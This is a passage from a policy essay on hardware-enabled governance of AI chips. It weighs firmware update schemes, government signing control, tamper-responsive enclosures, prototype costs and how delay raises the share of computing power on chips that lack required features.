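Petrie and colleagues recognise that governments could use these compulsory updates to tighten the rules indefinitely. As a safeguard, they suggest that owners could always return to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. This would protect a university with a few dozen chips but do much less for a company that trains frontier models, because the minimum rules would prohibit the large clusters it needs.

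The safeguard could also weaken security, because owners would still have the right to go back to the permanent firmware if someone found a flaw in it. According to Petrie and Aarne, an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so a government that once gained control of enough signatures might be able to keep that control.

A government would not have to share control of the hardware. Congress could adopt it and make the Commerce Department the only authorised signer. A processor that customers had accepted for checking location might later be used to enforce training limits, much as the FCC extended CALEA, the wiretap law, from telephones to broadband. A circuit that can only answer location challenges is less adaptable, but foreign buyers can trust it more for that reason.

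The costs are also untested. Petrie and colleagues described a prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, but the prototype was not meant to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of up to 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it, but that doesn't show what FlexHEG would cost.

The harm from a mistake depends on the enclosure's purpose. To check how a chip was used in the past, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. To guarantee how the chip will be used in the future, even if its owner is determined to get around the restrictions, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when it detected an attack, so one false alarm could destroy a processor worth $25,000 or more.

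### The cost of waiting

Chips sold while governments wait for better mechanisms will lack whatever hardware those governments later require. Owners can keep using these chips for less demanding work for years after newer chips displace them in frontier development.

Suppose that the total computing power in use doubles every year and that nobody retires old chips. If every chip added after 2027 has a certain feature, chips without it will supply about 6% of all computing power at the end of 2031. If the feature arrives two years later, they will supply 25%. Under these assumptions, each year of delay doubles the share without the feature.

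Waiting to set a standard for location checks in firmware has few benefits, because a company can replace a faulty check with a firmware update. Waiting would also do harm, because a smuggler who already has a chip can refuse the update that adds the check. The decision is harder for tamper-resistant hardware, because chipmakers cannot add protected circuits to a finished chip or remove bad ones.

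Waiting for better hardware makes sense only if somebody uses the time to build prototypes and pay skilled attackers to break them. Petrie and colleagues expected the research to take several years and wanted it to begin as soon as possible, before any government had decided to require the result. Without this work, a government that waits two years will know little more about which design to choose, and on the assumptions above, four times as much computing power will lack the feature.
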